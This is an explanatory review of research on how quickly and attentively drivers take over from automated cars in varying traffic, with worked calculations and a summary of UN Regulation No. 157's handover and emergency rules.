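If individual takeover times follow a log-normal curve, a common shape for reaction times, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and this ratio of mean to median, the median is 2.42 seconds. About 40% of drivers would need longer than the mean, one in twenty would need at least 5.3 seconds, and one in a hundred would need at least 7.4 seconds. With a budget of seven seconds, the slowest one in a hundred would reach the obstacle before responding.

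The real distribution of response times may well have a longer tail, because the published averages leave out drivers who never responded. Zhang and colleagues say their analysis cannot establish what time budget would be safe, because crashes may result from rare cases, such as a driver asleep at the wheel.

Takeovers in real cars look much faster. Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi collected 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers, whose averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds from this data. The drivers were probably testers who were already watching the road. If so, their times are a better guide to how quickly a supervising driver takes over at Level 2 than to how quickly someone who has been reading does at Level 3.

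### Switching off the automation before looking in the mirror

*Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, a study by Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath for the German insurers, compared how soon drivers act with how soon they check the traffic around them. Sixty people aged 20 to 76 drove on a simulated motorway, where the automated car travelled at 120 km/h. One group drove by hand, one watched the automation, and the other two used a tablet, one to read newspaper articles and one to play Tetris.

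In the Tetris group, 90% of drivers had looked at the road after 3 to 4 seconds, had their hands on the wheel and their feet on the pedals after 6 to 7 seconds, and had switched off the automation after 7 to 8 seconds. But it took 12 to 15 seconds for 90% to glance at a mirror and the speedometer, and a car at 120 km/h travels 400 to 500 m in that time. Some drivers may therefore have been in control for several seconds without knowing what was behind them, which is more dangerous when the next lane is full.

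These times come only from the most distracted of the four groups. If the 60 participants were divided equally, that group had fifteen people, and the 90% mark depends on one or two of them. Drivers who watched the automation were much quicker, and about 90% of them had their hands on the wheel after 2.5 seconds. The mirror and speedometer times also overstate the effect of automation, because manual drivers who were warned at the same point did not check their mirrors and speedometer at once either. The distracted drivers were at most 5 seconds behind them.

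The late glances did not lead to visibly worse driving either. When something critical happened after the request, the automated groups braked at least as early as the manual drivers and kept at least as much distance from the vehicle in front. They also had collisions and critical situations about as often as the manual drivers. The simulated car made this easier, because it kept driving safely until the driver took over and stopped by itself if nobody had taken over after ten seconds.

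The car had to stop for some drivers, so ten seconds, the usual minimum under UN Regulation No. 157, would not have been enough for everyone. Kuehn and colleagues conclude that the warning must last longer than eight seconds for at least 90% of drivers to react correctly. UDV's *Takeover times in highly automated driving (level3)*, a summary by the insurers' accident research body, adds that drivers could save some of that time if they did not have to put down a phone or tablet first. This fits the 1.33-second delay from handheld devices in the pooled studies.

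### The Delft formula

A fixed warning long enough for a distracted driver is longer than an attentive one needs. In their review, Liang and colleagues therefore propose an adaptive budget:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

Here the buffer is a margin the car sets in advance to give the driver time to brake or change lanes and to keep a slightly wrong prediction from causing harm.

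To estimate a suitable buffer, Liang and colleagues subtracted the takeover time from the time budget recommended in each of ten studies. The average takeover time was 2.65 seconds, and the average buffer was 6.00 seconds. Without one study that recommended 15 seconds, the average buffer is 5.34 seconds. More importantly, in eight of the ten studies the recommended budget was the longest or the only one that the researchers had tested. The studies are good evidence that very short warnings are harmful, but they don't establish that six seconds is the best buffer.

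Liang and colleagues expect a longer time budget to improve the outcome of a takeover up to a point, then gradually worsen it. With too little time, drivers overreact or crash, while more time lets them look around and act calmly. With too much, they may mistake the early request for a false alarm or find it inconvenient, and unnecessarily early takeovers are inefficient for traffic. The right budget also depends on speed. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment that found seven seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h.

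The evidence for the decline is weaker than the evidence for the improvement. Researchers who tested budgets from 3 to 60 seconds considered 10 seconds acceptable, but older people in another study preferred 45 seconds to 15. Liang and colleagues expect safety to stay high after the peak and mainly comfort and efficiency to decline. Safety might still fall if a driver dismisses an early request and goes back to reading. A car could reduce this risk by giving an early notice and then a more urgent request.

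### One experiment, three papers

The Delft researchers then ran a simulator experiment, first described in *Examining the Role of Driver Perception in Takeover Time* (Liang, Calvert and colleagues, 2024). The participants were 33 men and 24 women aged 18 to 81. Their car drove itself at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway until it was seven seconds, or 194 m, from two crashed vehicles. It then beeped three times and displayed a request to take over. The driver had to move into the left lane, pass the crash and return to the right lane.

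Each participant did this nine times, with traffic of 0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre and one of three versions of a memory task. In the task, they watched a blue box and pressed a button when its position matched the one zero, one or two steps earlier. The researchers balanced the order of the nine situations and sent each request 30 to 60 seconds after the automated drive began.

*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) and *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) appear to use the same data as the earlier paper. All three describe 57 drivers and the same nine situations. The earlier paper and *Multidimensional Assessment* also give the same ethics approval number and the same total of 513 takeovers. *Adaptive Time Budgets* reports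 the same numbers of men and women and the same average age as the earlier paper. Agreement between the papers is therefore not independent confirmation.

After each takeover, participants rated how demanding it had been and how capable they had felt. Denser traffic and harder memory tasks both raised perceived demand and lowered perceived capability. In the 2024 paper, Liang and colleagues sorted the takeovers by these ratings. Most of the resulting groups had average takeover times between 1.9 and 4.2 seconds, but takeovers with the highest reported demand and lowest reported capability averaged 6.60 seconds, which left 0.4 seconds of the budget. Because participants gave their ratings afterward, a slow response may itself have led them to rate the task as more difficult.

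Situation awareness mainly affected the first reactions. According to Liang and colleagues, drivers who reported being more alert before the request, and who looked at the road more often, were quicker to look back at the road and to press the button that enabled manual control. The time to the first deliberate steering or pedal input depended more on spare capacity, meaning perceived capability minus perceived demand. Once their model included spare capacity, adding situation awareness did not significantly improve its estimate of takeover time. This resembles the Munich result, in which traffic delayed the decision but not the return of the hands to the wheel.

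Nobody crashed, but denser traffic led to harder braking, sharper steering and a shorter minimum time to collision. Liang and colleagues found that drivers with a takeover buffer of five to six seconds performed best and felt safest, and they conclude that a buffer in this range may be best.

This conclusion has a serious weakness. Every driver had the same seven-second budget, so the buffer was seven seconds minus the takeover time. A driver with a six-second buffer had taken over in about a second, perhaps often because the situation was easy. The experiment shows that fast takeovers went well, but it can't show that a slow driver would do equally well with more time, or that buffers longer than seven seconds bring no further benefit.

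The researchers also asked participants how much more or less time they would have liked. Most wanted more than seven seconds. The median preferred buffer was 6.35 seconds among those who had taken over quickly and 5.30 seconds among the slower ones. The proposed rule therefore adds 6.35 seconds if the predicted takeover time is up to 3 seconds, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer.

Traffic density did not measurably change how long drivers needed to complete the evasive manoeuvre, which supports using a similar buffer on all roads. But the manoeuvre was always a single lane change. In the Shanghai experiment, where drivers went around the obstacle and back into their lane, they took almost two seconds longer in dense traffic.

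### Budgets for an empty road and a dense one

The Munich takeover times can serve as predictions for a worked example at 120 km/h. Liang and colleagues also give a straight-line formula for the budgets that drivers preferred:

preferred time budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14 seconds

| Road | Predicted takeover time | Budget from the two-part rule | Budget from the straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
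| Empty | 2.57 s | 8.92 s (297 m) | 8.35 s (278 m) |
| 20 vehicles per km | 3.51 s | 8.81 s (294 m) | 9.16 s (305 m) |

The two-part rule gives drivers slightly less time in dense traffic than on the empty road, although an adaptive budget is meant to do the opposite. This happens because the budget drops from 9.35 seconds at a predicted takeover time of exactly 3 seconds to 8.30 seconds just above it. The straight line has no such drop and gives the driver in traffic 0.8 seconds more, so it is the better starting point.

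Either version would help the slow driver in dense traffic from the Munich calculation. With a budget of 8.81 seconds, this driver, who responds after 5.9 seconds, would need to brake at 5.7 m/s² instead of about 15 m/s². If the longer warning delayed the response by about half a second, the driver would need to brake at roughly 7 m/s², which is still possible on a dry road.

However, a fixed budget of nine seconds would achieve the same. Liang and colleagues report that their two-part rule matched drivers' preferences with 13% less average error than a fixed seven seconds. Since most participants had asked for more than seven seconds, almost any longer budget might have done better. A fairer test would compare the adaptive budget with a fixed one equal to roughly its average length, and let people drive with both, since the Delft participants never experienced an adaptive budget.

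### Can the car predict the driver?

The car must predict the driver's takeover time before it sends the takeover request, because it uses the prediction to set the time budget. Liang and colleagues estimated takeover times from driver characteristics such as age, experience and driving style, with an average error of 1.01 seconds. Adding eye movements and the drivers' ratings reduced the error to 0.88 seconds. But the drivers gave those ratings after the takeover, and the eye-tracking period lasted until the lane change was complete, so a car could not have used all of this information in time.

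A one-second error is about as large as the difference between the empty and the dense road in Munich. It would also often put a driver on the wrong side of the three-second step. A prediction close to a driver's usual takeover time does not help when that driver is unusually tired.

A rougher prediction looks more practical. Cameras inside the car could detect a tablet in the driver's hands or closed eyes, each of which adds more than a second to takeover time in the pooled studies, and the outside sensors already detect surrounding traffic. The car could then choose from a few time budgets, giving the longest to a driver holding a tablet in dense traffic. Even this depends on reliable driver monitoring. Liang and colleagues class measures of traffic as widely validated for predicting takeover time, but list measures of the driver's visual attention as still emerging.

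### Can the car see far enough?

At 120 km/h, the budgets in the table require the car to recognise a problem about 300 m ahead. This should be feasible for roadworks on its map or the end of the stretch where it may drive itself, and the car could give much more notice of these. For a stationary vehicle, feasibility depends on what is between it and the car.

Suppose the automated car is following another car at 120 km/h with a gap of 45 m, and the car in front swerves two seconds before it would have hit a stationary van. The van is then 67 m ahead of the front car. With the 45 m gap and 5 m for the length of the front car, the van is 117 m from the automated car, or 3.5 seconds away. That is about the average takeover time in dense traffic, so the average driver would have no buffer, however well the automated car had predicted the driver's response.

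Liang and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They intend adaptive budgets mainly for situations that are not time-critical. After a sudden cut-in, for example, they say the car should send the request or take evasive action immediately. Zhang and colleagues recommend longer-range sensors or communication between vehicles. A warning from the car in front could reveal the hidden van earlier, but only if that car has the equipment to send one.

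A car that can't detect hazards further ahead can still gain time by slowing down. Gentle braking at 2 m/s² from the moment of the request would extend the seven seconds available in the Munich emergency to ten without any prediction, and would give the traffic behind time to slow down too. For the hidden van at 117 m, the same braking gains only half a second, so the car has to brake hard without waiting for the driver.

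## Attention, workload and trust during automated driving in traffic

The takeover experiments measured drivers' responses from the moment the car gave an alert. By then a driver may have been looking elsewhere for an hour, and at Level 2 the car may never give an alert. Researchers at the University of Leeds recorded what drivers do before any alert, in light and heavy traffic. Drivers watched the road much less during automated driving than when driving manually, although they paid somewhat more attention in heavy traffic. Month-long trials on real roads suggest that attention also declines as people get used to the automation.

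### Films and magazines on a simulated motorway

In *Behavioural changes in drivers experiencing highly-automated vehicle control in varying traffic conditions*, Jamson, Merat and colleagues (2013) observed 49 people who each drove more than 6,000 miles a year. Participants sat in a Jaguar body inside a dome that moved to imitate acceleration. They drove on a simulated three-lane British motorway, once manually and once with automation. Each drive took about 45 minutes and included 33 km in light traffic and 33 km in heavy traffic.

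The automation kept the car in its lane at 70 mph (113 km/h), or 1.5 seconds behind a slower vehicle. It could not overtake, so drivers who wanted to pass had to switch it off, change lanes by hand and switch it on again. Participants could take sweets, magazines and hand-held games into the car and choose a film to play on a dashboard screen. The researchers told them to use these whenever they felt it was appropriate, a freedom associated with Level 3 automation, but still regarded them as responsible for supervising the car, as drivers are at Level 2.

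Light traffic was 500 vehicles per hour in each lane and heavy traffic was 1,500, or about 4 and 13 vehicles per kilometre at 113 km/h. The heavy traffic moved unevenly, and at an average of 90 km/h its density would have been about 17, so it was busy but still flowing.

An eye tracker measured how often drivers looked at the centre of the road, defined as a 6-degree circle around the point each driver looked at most. When people drove by hand, 74.5% of their fixations fell inside the circle, compared with 54.0% under automation. Traffic made no difference when they drove by hand. Under automation, they looked at the centre more in heavy traffic than in light traffic, though still less than when driving by hand. The evidence for this traffic effect (p = 0.042) is much weaker than the evidence for the overall drop.

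The measure also counts a glance at a mirror as looking away. A good supervisor should check the mirrors more often in heavy traffic, so the measure may somewhat understate the drivers' attention there.

Much of the lost attention probably went to the films. Participants played them for 32.5% of the time under automation and 2.6% when driving manually. Radio use rose less, from 41.1% to 54.1%. Jamson and colleagues give these figures only for light and heavy traffic combined, so drivers in heavy traffic may have either switched the film off or left it running and looked up more often.

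Films may have become so popular because drivers no longer had to steer. In a related Leeds paper, 25 people who used only adaptive cruise control, which leaves the steering to the driver, played films for 4.0% of the time, hardly more than when driving by hand. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (de Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014), which summarises that paper, points out that a driver who steers has to look at the road at least every three seconds or so. Automating the steering removes this need, and with it a habit that also kept the driver informed about the traffic.

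### Tired eyes and short gaps

Drivers seemed sleepier under automation. The share of time their eyes were at least 75% closed, a common measure of drowsiness, rose from 1.8% in manual driving to 3.8% under automation. The increase was smaller in heavy traffic. However, people lower their eyelids when they look down at a screen, and an eye tracker might record some of this as eye closure. If so, the results for eye closure and gaze partly reflect the same behaviour.

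People also overtook less under automation. They spent 13.3% of the time in the fastest lane, compared with 32.3% when driving by hand, and mostly stayed in the middle lane even in heavy traffic. The researchers had told them to imagine a leisurely journey and encouraged them to use the system, so people in a hurry might behave differently. A driver who never changes lanes has little reason to keep track of the vehicles alongside, but drivers in the Munich experiment needed to know what was beside them when they had to avoid an obstacle.

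The automation kept safer distances than the drivers did in light traffic, but not in heavy traffic. Its software limited braking to about 2 m/s², and when the traffic ahead slowed, the gap sometimes became much shorter than 1.5 seconds.

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 113 km/h, 47 m behind another car, which brakes at 6 m/s² until it stops. If the automated car brakes at 2 m/s², it will hit the car in front. A supervising driver who brakes hard, at 8 m/s², can prevent the crash only by starting within about 3.2 seconds. In Munich, drivers in the densest traffic took 3.5 seconds on average to act, even with an audible warning.

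The Leeds drivers never faced this situation, because the researchers controlled the traffic so that the automation could always handle it. Jamson and colleagues acknowledge that this probably increased drivers' confidence in the automation. They also doubt that people would watch films so readily on a real motorway, where a mistake could hurt them.

### Spare attention and where it goes

Automated driving leaves drivers with more spare mental capacity. De Winter and colleagues combined 32 studies in which drivers rated their workload on a questionnaire, with the ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 100%. They also compared 12 studies that counted how many small tasks drivers completed on a display in the car, with the count during manual driving set at 100%. They classed any system that controls both speed and steering as highly automated driving, so the last row of the table covers such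 cars whether or not the driver must supervise them.

| Who drives | Average workload rating | Tasks completed on a display |
|---|---|---|
| The driver | 43.5% | 100% |
| The driver, with adaptive cruise control | 38.6% | 112% |
| The car controls speed and steering | 22.7% | 261% |

All 15 studies that compared highly automated with manual driving found a lower workload with automation, so there is little doubt that automation reduces workload, but the size of the reduction is less certain. Six of the 15 are experiments by Young and Stanton with unusually low ratings, and the other nine average about 28%. One experiment with ten participants, who completed more than five times as many tasks under automation, also raises the 261% figure. The median of the nine studies behind that figure is about 210%. Nearly all the studies took place in simulators and lasted about an hour on average.

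Stanton and Young also examined the effect of traffic in *Driver behaviour with adaptive cruise control* (2005), using a simulator at about 7, 15 and 23 vehicles per kilometre. Adaptive cruise control reduced drivers' workload, but also their situation awareness. The Munich researchers Gold, Körber and colleagues cite this study in *Taking Over Control From Highly Automated Vehicles in Complex Traffic Situations* (2016) for a ceiling effect above roughly 15 vehicles per kilometre. The Leeds experiment compared about 4 vehicles per kilometre with perhaps 13 to 17, so it covered the range in which additional traffic should matter most. Denser traffic might not have made its drivers any more attentive.

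The low workload of automated driving can make a driver more or less aware of the traffic, depending on what the driver does with the spare capacity. de Winter and colleagues describe a trial in which 12 people followed a convoy in a real military vehicle and looked out for objects such as barrels and cones. They spotted 47% of the objects when the vehicle drove itself and 39% when they drove. In a simulator study, people had to do visual tasks and had no such reason to look outside. They noticed 63% of sudden roadside events, such as sheep or police cars appearing, under automation and 77% when driving by hand.

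Drivers may also lose alertness without turning to another task. In a study of 25 people, drivers took 1.73 seconds to respond to a red lamp under automation and 1.06 seconds when driving by hand, and many complained of drowsiness after drives of about ten minutes. A moderately demanding task can therefore help. *The impact of Non-Driving Related Tasks on Take-over Performance*, by Jarosch, Gold and colleagues, cites an experiment in which people on a phone call braked sooner in an emergency than people with nothing to do. Their review concludes that mental tasks can either capture a driver's attention or keep the driver alert, depending on the circumstances. This may be why the guessing game in Munich had no measurable effect on takeover times.

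Inattention is most dangerous when the car gives no warning. In another simulator experiment that de Winter and colleagues review, the automation failed without warning just as the car in front braked hard. Among drivers whose car had controlled both steering and speed, 43% braked too late to avoid a collision, compared with 22% of those using only adaptive cruise control. Each group had 18 people, so the difference is about four drivers, but it is in the direction we would expect if drivers who steer pay more attention to the road.

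### Calibrated trust

How much drivers watch depends partly on how much they trust the car. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes two inappropriate ways of relying on automation. Misuse, which includes overreliance, is relying on automation where it is unreliable. Disuse is rejecting automation that would do the job, as when a driver switches off a good system because it once braked for a shadow.

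Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Kraus (2019), in *The more you know*, describes this as an ideal state in which neither misuse nor disuse occurs. Drivers can hardly reach it by studying the system. Lee and See argue that trust guides people's reliance on automation when the automation is too complex for them to understand completely. Few drivers know how a camera system classifies a stationary lorry, so they judge the car by their past journeys, and each journey without a problem gives them another reason to trust it.

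This experience can mislead, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a Level 2 car fails to brake for one in every 1,000 stationary vehicles, and a commuter meets one stationary vehicle on each of 250 working days a year. The chance of a year without a failure is 0.999 to the power of 250, so about 78% of such commuters would see the car brake correctly every time.

Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for learning from experience, gives an idea of what such a driver might conclude. For somebody who starts with no opinion and then sees *n* successes and no failures, it gives

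estimated chance of failure = 1 / (n + 2)

The estimate is 4.5% after a month of 20 working days and 0.4% after a year. This is still four times the true rate, so the driver is, if anything, too cautious about how often the car fails. But a 0.4% chance feels negligible, and by then the driver has looked at a phone many times without consequence.

Suppose 100,000 people drive such cars, which together fail 25,000 times a year. If 2% of drivers are looking away at the critical moment, 500 failures a year go unnoticed until it is too late. If habit raises this share to 20%, the number rises to 5,000, even though the cars fail no more often. Investigators have found overreliance of this kind in several fatal crashes.

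The driver in this example is roughly right about how often the car fails, but wrong to conclude that looking away is safe. The driver also learns little from experience about when failures are likely. A commuter may have seen the car brake 250 times for a van visible from far away, but that is poor evidence of how it will respond to a van hidden behind a lorry, which is the more common case in dense traffic. Drivers would supervise the car better if they trusted it less in particular situations than if they trusted it a little less everywhere.

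A single automation failure can quickly change how drivers behave. de Winter and colleagues cite an experiment in which the automation failed just as the car in front braked. Only 16 of 44 drivers responded the first time, but 36 responded the second time. They also cite a survey in which people who had owned adaptive cruise control for longer knew more about its limits. Experience therefore helps when drivers encounter the system's limits, which they often do if it regularly needs correction, but less often as it improves.

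Telling people about possible failures seems less effective. On a test track in Japan, 30 people rode in a real automated car. Researchers had told them that its steering might fail and that they would then have to intervene, but eight of them fell asleep.

### A month in an ordinary car

Field trials are a better guide to everyday behaviour than a single drive in a laboratory, because people on real roads choose when to use automation and what else to do. The older trials covered only adaptive cruise control, and their results differ. In 416 videos from a European trial called euroFOT, drivers were about three times as likely to do something other than drive when the system was on. In an American trial, 66 drivers spent 19% of the time on other activities whether the system was on or off. Both results are in the review by de Winter and colleagues. Drivers may also prefer to switch such systems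 on when the road is calm, which makes comparison with manual driving difficult.

In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan and colleagues (2021) lent cars for a month to 20 volunteers who were new to such systems. Ten drove a Range Rover with adaptive cruise control, and ten drove a Volvo S90 that could also steer within its lane. The researchers came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

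After a month, drivers using the Volvo's steering assistance were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone or taking both hands off the wheel, as they were at the start. Once used to it, they were also more than 12 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually. Ten drivers are too few for a precise estimate, but the change occurred within the same drivers and its direction is consistent with the trust calculation.

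In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported on two more month-long trials, with 29 people in Volvos and 14 in Teslas. The Volvo drivers did things other than driving more often when the assistance was on. The Tesla drivers covered more than 12,000 miles (about 19,000 km) using Autopilot and triggered 3,858 warnings to pay attention, about one every 5 km. They soon learned how quickly they had to respond to keep the warnings from escalating.

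A driver can nudge the wheel at the right moment to satisfy such a system, then go back to a phone. The warnings changed what people did, but responding promptly to one does not show that the driver has looked at the traffic.

The volunteers knew their borrowed cars were recording them, which should have made them more careful, if anything. Owners also have years to form habits, while the volunteers had only weeks. However, the headline figures combine all types of road and traffic, so they do not show whether people looked away more in a jam or on an empty motorway.

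### City streets and motorways in 2026

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared takeovers on motorways and city streets in *Driver Takeover Performance Under Different Driving Contexts and Non-Driving Tasks*, a simulator study from Xi'an, China. Each of the 18 drivers took over from a Level 3 system three times in each setting. Before each takeover request, they listened to music, watched an entertainment video, or read news and summarised it aloud.

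Drivers responded more slowly in the city. The average difference was 0.68 times its standard deviation across drivers, usually considered a medium-sized effect. Only 12 people remained in this comparison after the researchers removed invalid data, so an effect of this size corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04 and is only just distinguishable from chance. The difference between reading news and listening to music was smaller, at 0.50 standard deviations, and could easily be due to chance.

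Where drivers looked is more relevant to supervision. The more demanding tasks drew their attention away from the road, especially in the city, where there was more to watch. In interviews, drivers said they found city streets more complex. They also said they were more vigilant during demanding tasks, which is hard to reconcile with where they looked.

This seems to contradict the Leeds result, in which people looked back at the road more when it was more demanding. The most likely reason is that the Leeds drivers could stop watching a film whenever they wanted, whereas the Xi'an drivers had an assigned task to complete. If so, people can adjust their attention to the traffic as long as they are free to stop the other task. Someone with a work call or an unfinished message may feel much less free to stop. Liu and colleagues recommend that cars restrict such tasks more in complex urban traffic.

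### Whether heavy traffic keeps drivers alert

The optimistic view is that drivers pay more attention when traffic demands it. The Leeds drivers looked at the road more and closed their eyes less in heavy traffic, which Jamson and colleagues call promising. This would help explain the faster takeovers in heavy traffic that Sekadakis and Yannis reported, and it agrees with the Michigan experiment.

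The opposite view is that traffic jams make drivers less attentive. A driver who follows the same van at low speed for half an hour has nothing to decide and little to fear, and may be tempted to pick up a phone. Automation is also most attractive in jams, because stop-and-go driving is tedious.

There is less evidence about jams than about flowing traffic, and it is mixed. de Winter and colleagues describe a simulator experiment in which a low-speed version of adaptive cruise control helped 34 drivers in a jam notice signals at the edge of their vision slightly sooner, after 0.49 seconds instead of 0.52. But these drivers still had to steer, and the researchers had given them signals to look for. Commuters who drove a real car to work on a familiar route rated their workload at 14% with adaptive cruise control, compared with 34% when driving manually, which suggests that drivers could easily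 become bored on a daily journey.

The Japanese test-track study is closer to automated driving in a traffic jam. When the steering wheel suddenly turned by itself at 10 to 15 km/h, the typical driver responded after about one second, but some took more than five, especially after an hour of automated driving.

Each view is probably right about a different kind of traffic. At 90 km/h with vehicles on all sides, the danger is visible and many people will look up. In a jam, the low speed makes the road seem safe, so people are likely to look away, often without consequences. Even at Leeds, though, drivers in heavy traffic watched the road less than when they drove manually. Heavy traffic reduces inattention, but it is not a reliable safeguard.

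Many drivers switch adaptive cruise control off in dense traffic because they prefer to drive themselves. Those who leave automation on may be the ones who trust it most. If so, a laboratory study that assigns everyone to use automation will underestimate how relaxed these drivers are.

The most dangerous moment may come when a jam dissolves. Traffic can accelerate from 20 to 90 km/h within a minute, while the driver is still finishing a message that was fairly harmless to start at the lower speed. A driver supervising the automation has to notice this change to adjust to it. The Leeds experiment included such transitions, with 11 km between its light and heavy traffic sections, but the researchers recorded no data there and designed the change so that participants would not notice it.

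## Traffic-jam automation under UN Regulation No. 157

When a jam dissolves, a driver supervising a Level 2 car has to notice the change unaided, whereas a Level 3 car has to detect it and request a takeover before the automation reaches its limits. UN Regulation No. 157 specifies how the car must make this request, how long it must wait and what it must do if the driver doesn't respond. The car must resolve conflicts that are only a second or two away without the driver's help. This division of labour is sensible, but in dense traffic a car whose driver never responds may stop in the middle of a motorway.

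### From 60 to 130 km/h

The regulation covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate for long periods without driver input. These systems may operate only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical separation between the two directions of traffic, which in practice means motorways and similar roads. UN Regulation No. 171 covers Level 2 systems.

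The original regulation came into force in January 2021 with a limit of 60 km/h, according to *UN R157* on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. It applied only to passenger cars at first, then also to lorries and buses from 2022. The version in force since January 2023, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), allows speeds of up to 130 km/h and automatic lane changes.

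Germany had proposed both changes at a meeting in September 2020, before the original text was in force. According to the minutes reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, experts from France, China, the United Kingdom and several other countries broadly supported the proposals, but Switzerland opposed the higher speed. GlobalAutoRegs also records that Japan, Canada and the United States did not support the proposals.

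A system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre, for example to reach the hard shoulder. A system limited to 60 km/h may stop in its lane.

The regulation also sets minimum distances to the vehicle in front at speeds up to 60 km/h. A car must keep 10.8 m (1.3 seconds of travel) at 30 km/h and 26.7 m (1.6 seconds) at 60 km/h. If another vehicle cuts into this gap, the car must restore it without harsh braking unless there is an emergency. It must also try not to amplify the speed changes of the vehicle ahead, because doing so can turn light braking into a jam.

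Later supplements have mostly clarified details. The summaries in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) mention no change to the handover times or to the rule on vehicles cutting in. The fourth supplement, adopted in June 2025, limits routine lane changes to roads where the system can assess and handle the speed of vehicles approaching from behind. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025), it also requires the lane that a heavy vehicle enters to have a speed limit that applies to everyone.

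### From the request to the stop

The regulation distinguishes planned events, which are known in advance, from unplanned ones. For a planned event such as a motorway exit, the car must send its transition demand (the UN term for a takeover request) early enough to stop before the exit if the driver never responds. Unplanned events include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings, an approaching emergency vehicle and a load falling from a lorry. The car must send the demand as soon as it detects one of these.

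The table shows the sequence of events when a driver does not respond, and how far the car travels if it holds its speed until it begins to stop.

| Time since the request | What the car does | Distance at 60 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a visual signal and adds a sound or a vibration; switches off films and games on its own screens | 0 m | 0 m |
| 4 s at the latest | Intensifies the warning and adds a vibration or similar signal that the driver can feel | 67 m | 144 m |
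| 10 s at the earliest | Begins the minimal risk manoeuvre and switches on the hazard lights | 167 m | 361 m |
| 14 s at 60 km/h, 19 s at 130 km/h | Comes to a stop | 201 m | 524 m |

The last row assumes braking at 4 m/s², the most a car should normally use in this manoeuvre. A car holding 130 km/h must therefore send the request more than half a kilometre before a planned event.

If the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds before it starts to stop, but a hazard may be closer than that. If roadworks come into view only six seconds ahead, the car must request a takeover at once, keep driving and, if necessary, stop before the obstruction by itself.

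The Munich emergency would therefore be much less severe in a car approved under the regulation. The car must keep driving during the takeover request and be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from any speed at which the system operates, so the driver would take over a car that was already slowing down.

Ten seconds should be enough for most drivers to take over. On the log-normal curve from the earlier calculation, about 14 in every 10,000 takeover requests would end in an automatic stop because the driver needed longer, and perhaps more in practice.

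Severe failures, such as a sudden loss of tyre pressure or of an essential control unit, are an exception. The car may then begin to stop immediately and may no longer be able to meet the regulation's other requirements, so in these rare cases the driver could have much less help and time.

### Available, attentive and in control

The car must check that the driver is able to respond to a warning. If the driver unfastens the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second, the car must issue a transition demand, which is a request for the driver to take over. It must also monitor whether the driver is available, using signs such as blinking, eye closure, deliberate head or body movements and use of the controls. Unless at least two of these signs have confirmed within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available, the car gives a warning. If the driver does not react within 15 seconds,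 it must issue a transition demand.

If a driver falls asleep just after passing these checks, up to 30 seconds can pass before the car has to give a warning, 15 more before it requests a takeover and another 10 before it begins to stop. At 130 km/h, the car covers almost 2 km in these 55 seconds. A system that monitors eye closure well should react sooner, and the car remains responsible for avoiding crashes throughout.

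An available driver does not have to watch the road. A driver who is reading can still blink, move and be ready to respond. Whether the driver may use a phone depends on national traffic law, which the regulation does not change. The automatic switch-off applies only to the car's own screens, so a driver holding a phone still has to put it down.

The standard is higher during a takeover request, when the automation may switch off only once the driver is holding the wheel and the monitoring system confirms that the driver is attentive. The driver counts as attentive when looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors, or facing the driving task.

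The driver can also take over by steering firmly, by braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel, or by using a switch designed to prevent accidental presses. If the driver brakes without holding the wheel, the car slows, but the automation keeps steering and requests a takeover. This prevents the car from being left without steering when the driver brakes before taking the wheel.

Given the Munich results, it is a good idea to check a driver's attention as well as their hands. But a driver can pass the attention check by looking at the road ahead without checking a mirror, and the most distracted drivers in the German insurers' experiment were slow to check their mirrors. In dense traffic, a driver could therefore take over correctly under the regulation and then steer into a car alongside.

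The regulation also forbids the car to switch automatically from Level 3 to a function that continues to steer or control speed, because a driver might then believe the car was still driving itself. The car may, however, reduce corrective steering support gradually. Wintersberger and colleagues point out that drivers usually receive control abruptly in takeover experiments, and that a gradual transfer may be better in the middle of a manoeuvre. Emergency braking and stability control stay on after the takeover.

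### Conflicts too close for a takeover

The car must carry out an emergency manoeuvre when it faces an imminent collision risk, which the regulation defines as the risk of a collision that braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot prevent. With a stationary obstacle ahead, the car reaches this point 28 m away at 60 km/h and 130 m away at 130 km/h. It may then brake as hard as it can, steer around the obstacle within its lane, or both, without the driver's approval.

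A car with sufficient front, side and rear sensors may also swerve across a lane marking if this is at least as safe as braking. The swerve must not cause another collision or force a vehicle in the next lane to brake harder than it can manage. In dense traffic, these conditions will often leave braking as the only option.

During the manoeuvre, the automation may delay the driver's takeover until the danger has passed. It may also weaken or block the driver's steering or pedal input if it detects that the input would cause an imminent collision. This reverses the usual roles, since the automation is then checking the driver. After the manoeuvre, the automation continues to drive.

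The regulation is most precise about vehicles that cut in from another lane. The car must avoid a collision if

time to collision > v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where *v* is the closing speed in metres per second. The car must meet this requirement when the other vehicle's front wheel is 0.3 m past the lane marking, provided that its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds and it does not slow down.

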